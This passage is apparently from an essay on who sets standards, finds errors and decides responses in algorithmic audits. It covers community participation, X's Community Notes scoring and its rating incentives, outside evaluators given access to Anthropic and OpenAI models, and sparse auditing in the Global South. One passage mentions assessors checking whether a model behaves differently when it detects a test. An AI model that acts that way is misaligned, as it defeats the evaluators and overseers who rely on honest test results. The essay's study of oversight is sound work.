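Communities have a different problem with independence, because they are parties to the dispute. A claimant gains if the city counts her investigation as a mistake, and an Uber driver gains if waiting counts as work. People don't normally let one side of a dispute judge it. That is a good objection to giving a community the final word on disputed facts, but it applies equally to the company.

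Courts hear evidence from interested parties but let somebody else decide. Such evidence can be very informative. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite one in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about the condition of their streets. Complaints are therefore a useful guide to where auditors should look, but a poor measure of how common a problem is.

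Independence matters much less for questions about norms. People may vote, for example, even when they have a stake in the result. An auditor without a personal stake still has to choose a measure of error, and that choice will usually suit some people better than others, as it did in Amsterdam.

### Who speaks for a group

If a community is to have any authority, particular people have to exercise it. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving anything up. They separate three things that people call participation:

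- Participation as work is labour that improves a system, such as labelling data. The people doing it often receive no pay, and may not know they are doing it.
- Participation as consultation means asking people for their views, usually briefly, while the organisation keeps the decision.
- Participation as justice is a long-term relationship in which participants share power.

By this classification, the Twitter users who tested the photo crop did free work for the company, and Amsterdam's Participation Council was a consultation.

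Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues describe a more favourable case in *Power to the People?* (2022). Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings, so it could decide who used them and for what. This worked partly because people already trusted the broadcaster. Welfare claimants or rejected job applicants may have no such organisation.

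If nobody pays the participants, the panel will consist of people who can afford to work for free. If the company pays them, they depend on it as a hired auditor does. A common fund like the one in the Gujarat trial could pay both participants and auditors.

Professional auditors tend to endorse participation more often than they can document it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 19 of 46 auditors (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements probably explain some of the difference. Even when companies consult people, the results may not reach the engineers. The head of internal audit at one social media company recalled workshops full of sticky notes and said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

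Auditing for discrimination used to involve communities more. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these audits to the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when community groups ran "self-surveys" of local discrimination. Researchers provided training, but residents organised the surveys and did the interviews. In the 1970s the federal government sponsored large tests in which real people looked for homes, with help from community groups. Researchers later switched to sending fictitious applications, because a small team could send thousands and control every detail.

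That made the results more rigorous but narrower. A fictitious applicant can't attend an interview, so the test usually ends with the invitation. Of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 looked at who got a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurs after the invitation. Greater community involvement might not have fixed this, since tests with real people are expensive and hard to control. But someone who had been to many interviews without getting an offer would have had good reason to ask about that stage.

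### When a panel rewards agreement

A group's representatives may also change what they say in order to keep their position. There is some evidence of this from Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, explain, it does so by fitting this model to all the ratings:

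rating = overall baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The note's helpfulness is what remains after removing that effect, and X shows the note if this number is at least 0.4. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone:

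| | Majority raters who say "helpful" | Minority raters who say "helpful" | Average rating | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |

Note A has more support, but the model attributes much of it to slant, so the scoring rule gives a small minority considerable influence. This example ignores that the real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero.

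In September 2022 the company added a second rule, called Rating Impact. A volunteer's score now goes up when their rating matches the system's eventual verdict on a note and down when it doesn't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes. A volunteer who expects to be outvoted therefore has a reason to rate the way they think the verdict will go.

Alimohammadi and colleagues reran X's published code on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. The model estimates raters' viewpoints and places them on two sides. After the change, the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were on average closer to the centre. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts.

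It is hard to attribute the change to the new rule alone, because Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and Community Notes expanded soon afterwards. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing people who were already rating before October with those who joined in the next three months. The earlier group's viewpoint scores moved further, which is consistent with them adapting to a new rule. But people who joined after Musk's purchase may have differed in other ways.

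Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the model's measure of how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This could happen if people were hiding their real opinions or if they had become less partisan, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Researchers have proposed giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after a model accounts for their viewpoint and how generously they rate. This method predicted new ratings better than the existing one and doesn't penalize people for disagreeing with the majority. But it can also give more weight to people who are predictably wrong.

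Agreement on any community panel will rise if a company keeps the members who usually match the panel's verdict and drops the others. The danger is that the company may take this as a sign that the labels are getting better.

### Whom AI companies let in

Two AI companies recently chose outside technical organisations to inspect their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, has given six staff of METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in assessing what advanced models can do and independence from the company, such as not owning its shares.

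A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. None of the organisations that either company has admitted represents a group of people affected by its models.

It is sensible to leave much of this work to technical assessors, since a patients' group couldn't tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. But how much risk is acceptable is a question of norms, and the affected community is close to everyone, which is the problem Goodin raises. The companies have also kept much of the power to set the agenda. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

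The evaluators' independence is limited too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its six-week project. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on Transluce's requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

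In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

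METR has broader access to Anthropic, and Anthropic can't veto its reports. But METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers at least know to be careful.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself disclosed. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

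Partial access to data weakens reassuring audit findings more than alarming ones. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, auditors with incomplete data are more likely to underestimate disparities between groups. If they still find a large gap, people should take it seriously. The same probably applies to other faults that a company could hide.

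### Where hardly anybody audits

In much of the world, neither auditors nor communities get to examine the algorithms in use. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and roughly ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

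Some completed audits have not been published. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the count, examined a system that scored 3.9 million children in one Latin American country for their risk of harm. It concluded that the system in practice detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system but couldn't get access.

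The count includes Eticas's own work, and an organisation that does audits has an interest in showing that there are too few. The count also leaves out journalism and advocacy, which are more common. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be tiny compared with the number of systems. Academic research has a similar bias. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite it as finding that 84% used Western samples.

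Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, because nobody with influence over these systems has to pay for an audit. If so, a formal right to audit would achieve little for communities without the money to use it.

### Ways to divide the work

Several proposals give the three powers to different people:

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who finds the errors | Who decides the response |
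|---|---|---|---|
| Community-led audit | The community | The community and specialists | Whoever runs the system |
| Oversight board | A public board | Auditors whom the board or a regulator chooses | The regulator or the company |
| "Power test" | The organisation, with affected people | Existing auditors | An official whom affected people can reach |
| Court-ordered examination | The law | Technical experts | The court |
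| Funders' conditions | The funder | An independent evaluator | The funder, by withholding money |

The Eticas Foundation defines a community-led audit as one "integrating the voices and experiences of those most affected". This definition is weak because professionals could integrate people's experiences and still choose every question. In a stronger version, the community writes the standard and specialists only test against it. But turning a standard into a test can change it. If claimants ask for investigations to be fair, somebody has to choose whether to measure fairness by the false positive rate or by the share of flags that are wrong. Specialists could bring worked examples back to the community before testing begins, though this takes time and members may not agree.

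Raji and colleagues favour a public oversight board that would set standards for auditors and could discipline them. They also want a regulator to choose the auditors, or a central fund to pay them. This would deal with most of the conflicts of interest in New York's hiring law. It would help less when the government runs the system, as in Amsterdam, because auditors paid with public money would then be checking a public body. A board that accredits auditors might also shut out journalists and community groups, who have found many of the known problems.

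Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Auditors could add these questions to existing assessments without a new agency. But they can record that claimants had no power without giving them any. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want communities to have standing to influence a system's goals before deployment. Amsterdam's Participation Council had similar standing, and the city overruled it. A veto would have been stronger, but it would have let 15 appointed people block a system for everyone else, including any claimants who wanted it.

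Courts can best separate the powers to challenge a system, find its errors and decide the consequences. In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that could legally search only for fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations by technical experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and that judges ruled the system unconstitutional. But by then the searches had happened. A lawsuit also needs a law to enforce, so it wouldn't help people harmed by a system that breaks no law.

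Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that, in countries without such laws or regulators, development banks and charities make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. These funders have leverage, and the Inter-American Development Bank has already commissioned an audit of a system used in Brazilian hospitals. But a funder that has put money into a system may prefer to hear that it works, and the people the system scores have no vote in a foreign bank. Funders would at least have to require that the evaluations be published. Eticas completed three full audits in Latin America, and only the Brazilian one is public.
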